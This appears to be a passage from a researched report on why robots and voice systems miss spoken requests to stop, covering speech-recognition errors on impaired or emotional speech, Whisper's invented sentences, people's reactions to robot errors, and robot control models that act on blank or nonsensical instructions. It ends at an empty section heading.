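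It was also safe to assume that RoomLine's callers still wanted a room, and Skantze's operators learned the user's destination early, so any sensible question brought both sides closer to a shared goal. Someone who asks a machine to stop no longer wants it to finish its task, so a question that assumes they do is unlikely to reveal the objection. Exact words also matter more when someone asks a machine to stop. *Exploring non-understanding recovery* cites experiments by Schlangen and Fernández in which pairs of people talked over equally noisy connections. The pairs asked for clarification much more often when one person was dictating to the other than when they were solving a problem together. A spoken stop command is closer to dictation, because the whole request may depend on a single word.

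Users had the impression that Skantze's operators had understood them. In a moving machine, that impression would be dangerous, because a passenger who believes the car has understood a request to stop may wait for it to do so instead of calling for help.

A non-understanding does little harm on the telephone because nothing happens until the caller speaks again, so RoomLine could safely reject doubtful interpretations. A moving robot that rejects a doubtful "stop" keeps moving. A car would also keep moving while it worked through the sequence of apologies and help. If each of the first two steps takes five seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres before it begins to transfer the passenger to a human.

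Some newer safeguards could make missed requests more common. The layer proposed by Latif and colleagues requires the speaker to be authorised. This is sensible when a guest tells a house to unlock its front door, but a delivery robot with the same rule could ignore a pedestrian who tells it to stop, because the pedestrian is not an authorised user either.

In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries, which can also place emergency calls. It could not interpret 6–7% of requests. In one case the software transcribed what was apparently "aufhören", German for "stop", as the meaningless "Aufhorn". About 71% of the distinct inputs it could not interpret were background speech or accidental activations, so the researchers tested filters that would silently discard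 such input. The filter with the best overall score let through 90% of the genuine requests, so one in ten would get no response. The researchers describe missed emergency calls as highly damaging, but their scores count every error equally.

Skantze's narrow questions could still be useful if the machine stops first. A robot that hears a shout it cannot interpret could halt somewhere safe and ask "Shall I carry on?" The likely answers are few and easy to recognise, and while the robot stands still, another failed exchange mostly just causes delay. Its designers should not count on people remembering a special command. RoomLine's callers had learned beforehand that they could say "help" at any point, but did so in only 7 of 226 sessions.

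## Speech that machines mishear and robots that do not notice

RoomLine's recogniser got about twice as many words wrong with non-native speakers as with native speakers. Recognisers have improved since then, but they still do badly with some voices, including those of stroke survivors and people too frightened to speak clearly, who may urgently need a machine to stop or fetch help. When the recogniser fails, the machine could in principle detect from the person's face or behaviour that something is wrong.

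### Slurred, halting and accented speech

Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to find and produce words. People with aphasia repeat words, break off and start again, and fill gaps with "uh" and "um". *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research in which speech recognisers had word error rates of 20–60% on aphasic speech, with a mean of 38%.

Dysarthria is slurred speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested several models on 11,218 recordings that human assessors had rated for severity, from 1 (normal) to 5. Every model's accuracy fell most steeply between levels 2 and 3, so a recogniser that can transcribe slightly slurred speech may fail when tiredness or illness makes the same speaker's slur worse.

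Specialised recognisers do better. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates of 18.90% and 6.38% on two standard collections of dysarthric speech. Training a recogniser further on recordings of one person can also reduce errors substantially. This suits a device someone uses at home, but a delivery robot has no recordings of a stranger who shouts at it.

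The word error rate is also a poor guide to danger. If a person says N words, and the transcript replaces S of them, drops D and adds I that nobody said, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If someone says "uh stop stop the the robot" and the transcript reads "stop the robot", three of the six words are missing, an error rate of 50%, but the command is intact. If "don't stop here" is transcribed as "stop here", the error rate is only 33%, but the meaning is reversed. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that the error rate alone cannot show whether a recogniser is useful to a person with a speech disorder.

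*Smart Speakers as an Environmental Control Unit for Severe Motor Dependence* describes a young man with muscular dystrophy who uses a smart speaker to control devices in his home. He says that it sometimes fails to understand him and then understands another person who says the same thing. Being "a bit more clogged up" is enough to cause trouble. The device did not fully support European Portuguese, so he and his carers also had to imitate Brazilian intonation.

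Published error rates can make speech recognisers look better than they are. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) evaluated recognisers with *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, a set of tests from the voice technology company Hume AI. Accents, emotion and background noise exposed failures that tests on clean speech miss. They also checked 11 recognisers for signs of having memorised a popular test. In one of the four checks, they silenced names and numbers in the recordings, and some recognisers wrote the missing words anyway. Most of the 11 failed at least one check.

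### Shouting and crying

Emotion makes speech recognition harder, though most of the evidence is about mild emotion. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports that Google's recogniser made significantly more errors on emotional conversation than on controlled recordings. Conversation is also less tidy than controlled speech, so emotion may explain only part of the difference. *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) avoided that problem by using synthetic voices with good sound quality. The recogniser still made more errors on emotional speech than on neutral speech, mainly by substituting wrong words. But many of the synthetic voices did not sound very emotional.

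Speech recognition error rates for people who are screaming or sobbing are hard to find. One likely reason is that researchers cannot ethically terrify people to record them, and an actor's scream may differ from a real one. The designer of a voice-operated stop therefore has little basis for estimating how often it will fail in an emergency.

A machine that gets the words right may still miss the tone. Ayllon and colleagues tested 15 voice agents on situations such as a user saying "yes" in a frightened or reluctant voice. Human raters scored the agents' replies to the audio and to a transcript alone. In one set of nine scenarios, only four agents did better with the audio and ten did worse. In a second set of ten scenarios, ten agents did better with the audio and five did worse. Nine agents did better with the audio in one set and worse in the other, so hearing the voice was no reliable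 advantage, although with so few scenarios some of this switching may be chance.

### Sentences that nobody said

Some recognisers add whole sentences that the speaker never said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied Whisper, a recogniser OpenAI released in 2022. They used interviews from the research archive AphasiaBank, in which people with and without aphasia retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives. The 437 speakers provided 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds each.

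The researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. Invented passages usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for transcripts that differed and were longer than what the person had said, and checked them by hand. They found invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. This method misses invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rates were probably higher.

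The rest of the transcript was often accurate. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Koenecke and colleagues classified 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. Some of these contained descriptions of violence, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some contained text that sounded like a newscaster or referred the reader to a website.

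Whisper seems more likely to invent text when a speaker pauses. It predicts each word partly from the sound and partly from the words it has already written. During a pause the sound gives little guidance, and Koenecke and colleagues suggest that Whisper then bases words on background noise. This would affect people with aphasia most, since an average of 41% of their recording time contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

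Pauses appear to explain only part of the gap between the groups. The researchers' statistical model predicts the odds of an invention from several features of the speaker and the recording. At the two groups' average values, the longer pauses of speakers with aphasia raise the odds by about 28%, but these speakers also say fewer words per recording, which lowers the odds by about 20% and nearly cancels the effect. Aphasia itself raises the odds by a further 44% for reasons that cannot be identified from the model, though this estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

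By December 2023 OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable text from the same recordings. However, the researchers had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another service might fail on different ones.

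Whisper invented text far more often when later studies tested it on sounds that contain no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that a version called large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings, as quoted in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88% for the same version on a different set of sounds. The rate evidently depends on the sounds used. A smaller version invented text for 72.63% of the second set, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

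The fault can also spread to other recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained newer models, such as Distil-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper produced. Existing repairs are incomplete. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the signals inside large-v3 while it processed a recording, which cut its hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33% with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version that produced no harmful inventions on Koenecke's recordings but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

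### How an invention hides a failure

Suppose a man with aphasia wants a robot that is lifting him out of bed to stop. He says "st–" and struggles to finish the word. If the recogniser returns nothing, or a guess with a low score, the robot's software registers a non-understanding and can pause and ask. If the recogniser invents a fluent sentence to fill the silence, the result is a misunderstanding, because the software receives what looks like ordinary speech. A rejection threshold helps only if the invented sentence scores low, which is unlikely if the score mainly reflects how natural the sentence is.

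Short invented phrases may be more dangerous than strange ones. A robot would probably find no instruction in an invented sentence about a stroller, but *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* lists repeated acknowledgements among the common inventions. Suppose a robot asks "Shall I carry on?" and the person cannot answer. If the recogniser writes text for 40% of speechless recordings, and we assume for illustration that one in ten of those texts is something like "okay", the robot will take silence as consent 4% of the time. A safer design would require a positive answer by some other means, such as a button, before the robot resumes anything dangerous.

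Engineers can also place a filter in front of the recogniser that passes on only sounds it classifies as speech. This should prevent many inventions, but it may also discard a scream. Aparin and colleagues found that a simple classifier can separate inventions from genuine transcripts using Whisper's internal signals, which suggests a better option. A robot could use such a classifier to mark a transcript as unreliable, turning the misunderstanding back into a non-understanding. It could then treat the sound itself as a possible reason to stop.

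*Failures and repairs in human-robot communication* (Förster and Holthaus, 2025) summarises reports that robots often cannot hear people because they have too few microphones, their microphones are behind covering material, or their own noise drowns out speech. These faults would be fairly easy to avoid if designers planned for speech from the start. A robot that cannot hear people has to rely on what it can see.

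### Faces that give little away

In the recipe experiment by Janssens and colleagues, neither software nor human viewers could reliably tell from silent video of the users when the robot had made a mistake, though none of the mistakes involved mishearing.

Users had marked 27.2% of the 2,600 exchanges in the conversations as containing a mistake. Software selected the three moments in each exchange when the user's face moved most. The researchers compared three ways of describing the images: two general-purpose image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a program that reduces a face to 52 numbers for features such as the position of the brows. They used another network to look for patterns over time.

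They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake than to a randomly chosen one without. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.48.

To check that the method could work at all, the researchers applied it to 139 short internet clips of people who looked either plainly confused or neutral. The AUC rose to 0.78, so the software could recognise an exaggerated expression. Its accuracy was 69.7%, but a program that always answered "confused" would have done as well, because 70% of the clips showed confusion.

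The same caution applies to the human viewers' results. They watched 20 exchanges, of which 6 contained a mistake, so answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70% of the time. The best of the 17 viewers only matched that figure, the worst got 35%, and they agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance. The video was silent, so they could not hear the users' tone of voice. Users also had a button for reporting mistakes, which may have made them less likely to frown at the robot.

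### Reactions to a coffee robot

People reacted far more visibly when a robot made a mistake in a physical task. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make occasional errors, such as brewing without a cup, and it made others on its own. The 49 participants experienced 43 errors and reacted visibly or audibly to all but one.

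These reactions would still be hard for a robot to use. People smiled after 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of all visits. The comparison is rough, because a visit lasted more than five minutes and gave people more time to smile, but a smile alone is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. A shocked expression is better evidence, because it followed 23% of errors and appeared at other times in only 3% of visits, but a robot that relied on it would miss about three-quarters of its errors. Only 14% of errors led anyone to speak to the robot itself.

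The most distinctive response was physical help, which people gave after 44% of errors and never when there was no error. The robot could not recognise help, and some attempts to help caused new errors. The arm paused whenever a camera detected a hand in the working area, but the software treated the hand as an intrusion and prompted the person to remove it.

The first visible reaction also came late, on average 18.8 seconds after someone could first have spotted the error. The times varied widely, and people would presumably react faster if the arm swung towards them. When the robot dropped a coffee capsule, it still made the loading movements, closed the machine and brewed plain hot water. Onlookers' comments became more explicit as such errors unfolded, and a robot that understood the comments could have learned what had gone wrong.

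In groups, somebody volunteered details about 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people on their own. Groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, while people on their own produced almost none. A person alone with a robot is therefore less likely to explain the problem aloud, and has nobody nearby to help.

Stiber and colleagues knew when each error had happened and looked for a reaction afterwards. A robot has to infer a possible error from a reaction, and a high rate of reactions after errors does not show that it can. If people laugh after nearly every error but also laugh at jokes, a robot that stops at every laugh will often stop needlessly.

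### Children who look for an adult

Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, studied what children do when a robot openly fails to understand them. The 59 children, aged 8 to 10 and nearly all Portuguese, each sat in a classroom with a small nodding robot called Simon, which a hidden human controlled (a Wizard-of-Oz study). At the end of a short session, Simon told the child to ask it to call the researcher. Simon then answered "Sorry I do not understand" three times before agreeing.

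The children tried hard to repair the exchange by repeating or simplifying the request, speaking more slowly, moving closer, or switching from a command to a polite question with "please". Most looked confused at first, and by the third failure frustration was the most common emotion. They also took longer to respond each time. A program that treats silence as a loss of interest, as LookOut did, could end the exchange while a child is still working out what to say.

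After the second failure, many more children stopped talking to Simon and looked for the researcher. Some stood up or left the room. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment had mostly kept trying on their own, although seven gave up after the third failure. The task probably exaggerated the difference, because the children had been trying to get the researcher all along, so it was sensible to look for her. Parreira and colleagues make this point and describe the behaviour as competent problem-solving.

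They recommend that robots treat a child's search for an adult as a valid request for help and call a human. This would let the child escalate a problem without words. But the robot must be able to see the search, and the children moved so much that face and body tracking software lost them. Several cameras might solve this in a classroom. If no adult is nearby, the child's strategy fails unless the robot can reach one remotely.

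The children rated Simon's competence and their trust in it about the same before and after the failures. This kept the session friendly, but a child who still trusts a machine after three failures may also rely on it in an emergency.

### What assistants reply to nonsense

Simon's apology at least made the failure clear. Apple's Siri and Google Assistant often gave no sign of failure when Galbraith (2024) tested them in English and Spanish for *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants*. He made ordinary requests but replaced the crucial word, such as the name of a song or street, with the nonsense syllables "tatata".

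The assistants most often took the syllables literally, in 14 of 60 cases, and, for example, looked for a street of that name. In another 11 cases they searched the internet. Galbraith's totals imply that they asked for the missing information only seven times. Neither assistant ever said "huh?", which people in many languages use to show that they have missed something.

Voice assistants also had trouble when Galbraith said "huh?". He made requests that needed more detail, waited for the assistant's question and replied "huh?" or the Spanish "¿eh?". Google Assistant abandoned the request or fell silent 36 of 40 times. Siri did better and asked again 17 of 40 times.

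Galbraith then showed sample dialogues to 100 people. They liked requests for the missing information most, admissions that the assistant had not understood second, and internet searches least. By his model's estimates, the odds of a better rating were about 25 times as high for a clarifying question as for a search. The participants judged these exchanges on a screen and were not making requests of their own. The tests also used a single speaker and older software, so current assistants may respond differently.

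A wrong web search on a phone wastes a few seconds, and the user can see the mistake. If a robot treats a meaningless sound as a command, it may start moving before anyone realises it has misunderstood.

### Warning people in advance

A robot can also tell people about its limits before anything goes wrong. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested this with a humanoid waiter in a kitchen laboratory in Sweden. Participants asked for a table and ordered food on three separate visits, and the researchers analysed results from 113 people in three groups. For the first group, the robot only apologised when it detected a problem, then carried on. For the second, it also explained what it had understood and what it had expected to hear. For the third, it said at the start that it was a robot and might not understand everything, in which case people would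 need to repeat themselves.

After the first visit, people who had heard the advance warning enjoyed the conversation more than those who got only apologies (3.93 against 3.34 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to use the robot again (4.00 against 3.48). Their ratings of its ease of use and their trust in its performance were not significantly higher. Explaining problems only after they occurred was not significantly better than apologising.

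The later explanations had two disadvantages. In a small sample of recordings, the robot happened to misunderstand the people who received them more than twice as often as those who received only apologies. The robot also had to detect a problem before it could explain it, so people heard nothing when the microphone missed their words. In the 15 lowest-rated conversations, the robot failed to pick up speech 34 times and misrecognised it only 13 times. An announcement at the start reaches people even if the robot later fails to notice a problem.

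The warning may also have changed what people did when the robot missed their words. In the lowest-rated conversations, participants in the warning group repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while those in the apology group looked confused and waited. For safety, this difference may matter more than enjoyment, because someone who waits for a moving machine to respond loses time to try again or get out of the way. The evidence is thin because it comes from only five conversations per group. The groups also differed in experience, as 11 people in the apology group had no familiarity with social robots, compared with 3 in the warning group.

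People who had heard the warning spoke in longer and more varied sentences. That suits ordering dinner but could be unhelpful in an emergency, because a recogniser has a better chance with a short, familiar command. A spoken introduction also reaches only those who are there when the conversation begins, so a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot halfway through its route would need a sign on the robot.

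Reimann and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers without severe speech or hearing impairments, so their results do not show whether a warning would help people with aphasia or dysarthria. These people may already know that machines misunderstand them and may need another way to make the robot stop.

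## Robot control models that carry out a task when the instruction is gibberish

When a speech recogniser mishears someone, it passes the wrong words, or none, to the software that moves the robot. In many newer robots, this software is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave each of six such models a blank instruction 200 times in a simulated kitchen. The robot arm started to move every time, and with five of the models it often finished a task that nobody had asked for.

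### From an instruction to a movement

Much of the research uses two models: π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from the chipmaker Nvidia. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how they produce movement:

1. The software takes in the instruction, the camera images and the current position of the arm.
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text, turns the words and images into long lists of numbers.
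3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into a short series of movements, using those lists as a guide.
4. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and begins again with the same instruction.

To train the action expert, engineers take a movement x₁ from a recorded demonstration and mix it with random noise x₀:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

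The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the change from the noise to the demonstrated movement. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise and applies the changes it predicts.

A vision-language-action model outputs a movement whatever the instruction was. The RoomLine telephone system could reject a doubtful interpretation and ask again, but a vision-language-action model has no output that means "not understood". It could in principle output a movement of zero, but its training does little to encourage this. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has done the task, and some engineers also delete the moments in which the robot stands still. Jang and colleagues point out that such training data contain no example in which the right response is to hold still.

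### Scenes that give the task away

People usually record demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. If every picture of a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", a model can learn to open cabinets without using the words at all. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with a limit from information theory. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

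I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much knowing either the instruction or the action helps predict the other once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, that uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If only one task occurs there, it is zero, and a model that ignores the instruction can fit the training data as well as one that uses it.

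Lian and colleagues trained a robot control model on images alone, without instructions. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of its four sets (Spatial, Object and Long), each scene goes with a single task, and the model without instructions came within 8 percentage points of the normal one or slightly beat it. In the fourth set, Goal, ten tasks share the same kitchen scene. The model without instructions scored 9.8% on this set, about what it would get by always doing the same task, while the normal model scored 97.4%.

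### Nonsense, blanks and absent objects

The best-known demonstration is in *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm still fetched the salad dressing along nearly the same path. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup. These were individual observations in a scene with one familiar task, so they show that the failure happens but not how common it is.

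*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot control models under seven kinds of change. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 points, the second-smallest drop. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position lowered success far more. The effect of rewriting the instructions varied widely between models. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points, while a later version of it, OpenVLA-OFT, lost only 15.6.

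Fei and colleagues then gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate on the Object set barely changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long set. This is hard to reconcile with earlier research, cited by Jang and colleagues, in which OpenVLA-OFT did the intended task in at most 12% of episodes from the Goal set when the instruction was blank. In another test, Fei and colleagues changed the requested object from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, with both in view. Success fell almost to zero because the models tended to fetch the soup.

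### Random sentences do lower success

Studies from October 2026 suggest that these models do not entirely disregard language. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced whole instructions with unrelated sentences and measured how often four models still did the original task. Two of the four, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table compares the results with those of the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions.

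| LIBERO set | Trained without instructions | π0.5, random sentence | GR00T N1.7, random sentence | FastWAM, random sentence | LingBot-VA, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 66.4% | 53.2% | 37.4% | 75.2% |
| Object | 99.6% | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| Long | 86.0% | 78.6% | 59.6% | 47.6% | 79.8% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

With the normal instructions, all four models scored at least 92% on every set, so the random sentences clearly affected them. On the three sets where the scene alone shows what the task is, the random sentences also made them do worse than the model that had never received any words. Most likely, unfamiliar text disrupts the robot's movements, much as an unfamiliar camera angle does, so the lower scores do not show that the models detected that the instructions were meaningless.

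Replacing only the names of objects with random nouns hurt performance less. π0.5's success rate changed by less than 2 percentage points on Spatial, Object and Long, but fell from 98.0% to 81.5% on Goal.

Jiang and colleagues also asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. On the Object set, the arm went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. In six scenes with real robots, GR00T N1.7 went for the original object 94.2% of the time and π0.5 80.8%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the requested object from both models' internal signals almost perfectly, so the information had reached the network even though it rarely determined what the arm picked up.

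### Doing the wrong task is not refusing

A success rate measures only how often the robot did the intended task. If it falls from 96% to 9%, the arm may have stood still, fumbled or done something else. Jang and colleagues separated these outcomes on the Goal set by checking after every step whether any of the ten tasks was complete. They counted the arm as standing still only if it touched nothing, completed no task and stayed within 5 cm of where it began.

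| Model | Intended task, normal instruction | Intended task, blank instruction | Any task, blank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 9.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, further trained by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 6.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 5.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's version | 96.0% | 3.0% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 2.5% | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Without an instruction, none of the models held still in any episode. π0.5 finished some task in 188 of 200 episodes, most often putting a bowl on a plate, although by the usual measure it appears to do almost nothing. SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but the stove was the first thing its gripper touched in 198 of 200 episodes. The instructions "Do something" and "xxx" did not make any of the models hold still either.

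The two GR00T models do use language to choose among tasks. When Jang and colleagues gave them the instruction for another task in the same scene, the models did that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. When the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the models moved every time and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) sets a stricter standard for calling such behaviour a refusal. The model must first show that it can do the task when the instruction fits the scene, so that a lack of skill is not counted as a refusal. It must then hold back the task's movements when the instruction does not fit.

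### Where the words take effect

Wulff and Cangelosi looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with a method called activation patching. They ran a model once with the correct instruction and once with a corrupted one, and saved the internal signals from both runs. They then repeated the corrupted run but replaced the signals at one layer with those from the correct run. The effect of that layer is

effect = error after the replacement − error of the corrupted run,

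where the error measures how far the model's prediction is from the demonstrated movement. If the error changes a lot, the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

In GR00T N1.7, most of the effect was in roughly the first ten of the action expert's 32 layers, in a regular pattern that matched the layers where the action expert draws on the vision-language model. In π0.5, whose two networks share their attention layers, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and a few later ones. Both models reacted strongly to a blank instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" in place of "right", but only a little to rewording or to the names of objects that were not in the scene. For GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object made about as much difference as using a synonym.

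The results for π0.5 are less certain. Full patching is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi relied largely on a faster approximation, which they checked against full patching on selected layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. The study also compared every movement with the original demonstration, so it shows that words influence movement but not that the model interprets them correctly.

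These studies' findings are compatible once we account for differences in the task, the corruption and the model. In a scene with one familiar task, a model can succeed without usable words, which is why the salad dressing still reached the basket. When a scene allows several tasks, a blank instruction changes what the arm does, and the arm rarely carries out the intended task. That fits the strong internal reaction that Wulff and Cangelosi measured, but the arm does another task or fails in its attempt instead of standing still. Naming an absent object changes little inside the model. Consistent with this, the GR00T model that Jang and colleagues trained completed a task in 63.5% of episodes when the instruction named something that wasn't there. The size of each effect also depends on the model. A random sentence cut FastWAM's success on Spatial by more than half but LingBot-VA's by about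 a quarter.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests that gave typed instructions to simulated arms at a table or kitchen counter. Jang and colleagues used a single kitchen layout, included no hazardous tasks and did not measure harm. None of the tests involved a distressed person. Someone who leaned in to push the arm away would change the camera image, and these models are very sensitive to that image. The tests do not show whether the change would stop the arm or just make it move erratically.

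### "Slower" and "stop pushing"

A person having trouble with a robot is more likely to object to how it is moving than to name a new task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models can use corrections to their movement. They collected failed attempts at simulated pick-and-place tasks and had a separate AI model watch each failure and write a correction, such as where to move the gripper. They then repeated each attempt with the correction added to the original instruction and, for comparison, with a reversed correction that gave the opposite advice.

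Three general-purpose models recovered from 12.8% of 390 failures with the correct advice and 11.8% with the opposite advice. With no advice and a fresh random start, they recovered from 28.2%. The fresh start had an advantage because the attempts with advice reused the random numbers of the failed run, but this is less likely to explain why correct and opposite advice gave such similar results. When another AI model described the next step throughout the task, the three models' average success fell from 69.4% to 56.5%. A person who keeps calling out directions to such a robot may therefore make it more likely to fail.

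Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole recording. The words stay the same while the robot reaches, grips and lifts, so the model has no chance to learn how different words should change a movement. The researchers split 43,771 recordings into short segments and added a description of the movement in each. After this training, the arm moved in the direction of the correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with 53% for models trained on the original instructions. Chance would give 50%.

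The improvement did not extend to unfamiliar instructions. In one test, a transparent barrier, invisible to the camera, blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction told the robot which side was open. In every successful episode with every model, the gripper passed over the barrier. The new descriptions had mostly covered direction and seldom which side to approach from. None of these tests measured whether a robot slowed down or pushed less hard when told to. A model would probably need training examples of those instructions too.

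What the camera shows can also outweigh the instruction. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on short commands such as "lower the object downward toward the target". When the picture matched the command, the arm moved in the right direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% without a picture, and to 35% with a picture from a recording of the opposite movement. A plea to stop or back away is likely to conflict with the picture in the same way, because the scene still looks like the middle of a task.

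### Training that gives words more weight

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, penalises a model for disregarding language. During training, one branch of the network predicts the movement from the images alone, while another also uses the instruction. The training then rewards a high value of

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)],

where π is the probability of the action given both image and instruction, and p is its probability given only the image. If the instruction makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. If it raises the probability of the right action from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.

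This raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%, but it did not make the model respond to advice about how to move. Park and colleagues included LangForce in their tests, and running commentary lowered its success from 73.6% to 56.9%.

Lin and colleagues instead trained models on words and movements without pictures, using 33,000 short segments cut from existing recordings. Mixing these segments into ordinary training raised success by up to 17.8 points in simulation and by 45 points on real robots. As with LangForce, these gains are in task completion, and a robot that follows instructions better may still act on a meaningless one.

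### Training a robot to hold still or refuse

An engineer could block all movement when the instruction is blank, but the robot could still act on "xxx" or on any sentence that a speech recogniser invents from silence. Jang and colleagues tested three other methods.

The simplest attempted fix was to put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. All six models still moved in every episode, even when those words were the entire instruction. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than without it, and SmolVLA's success with genuine instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

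In the second method, the software computes the robot's first movements twice before the robot starts, once with the given instruction and once with a blank one. If the two results differ by no more than the model's usual random variation, the instruction has had no detectable effect and the robot holds still. With five of the models, this kept the arm still in 96–100% of episodes with blank, vague or nonsense instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5% of genuine ones. With π0.5, it let the arm move in 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of genuine instructions.

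For the third method, Jang and colleagues retrained GR00T N1.7, replacing 15% of the instructions with blanks, vague sentences or random letters and teaching the model to hold still in response. In 1,800 episodes with such instructions, the retrained models never completed a task and almost never touched anything, but they kept making tiny movements that added up. The amount of drift varied widely among three models whose training differed only in its random starting point. One kept its arm within 5 cm of its starting position in at least 87.5% of episodes for every type of input, while another did so in as few as 1% of episodes, depending on the input.

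The retrained models could recognize nonsense, but not whether a well-formed request was possible. When the instruction named an absent object, they moved every time and completed some task in 66–70% of episodes. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes an easy way to produce the missing training examples of impossible requests. The method pairs recordings with instructions from other scenes, keeps the pairs in which at least one named object is absent, and labels them with no movement. This only partly solved the problem.

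Other researchers train the robot to reply. *Do What?* (2025) describes a model that checks whether an instruction fits the scene before acting. If it doesn't fit, the model points out the problem in words and may suggest an alternative. According to the project's page, *IVA*, the training data pair possible requests with impossible ones, and the model still does well on the possible ones. It reportedly improved on the baseline by 97.56% in detecting false requests and 50.78% in responding to them successfully. If the first figure is in percentage points, the baseline detected almost no false requests.

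Refusing can also cause problems. *VLN-NF* (2026) deals with robots that search a building for an object that may not be there. Simply adding a "not found" option can make them give up before they have looked properly. Some planning systems ask a person to choose between interpretations, which avoids a flat refusal but requires the person to answer.

Detecting impossible requests also does little to help with a plea to stop. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists several kinds of instruction that a robot should decline, including those that name a missing object, demand something physically impossible, contradict themselves or ask for something already done. "Stop" is a feasible request that the robot should obey by abandoning its current task, so it fits none of these categories.

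### Stopping halfway through

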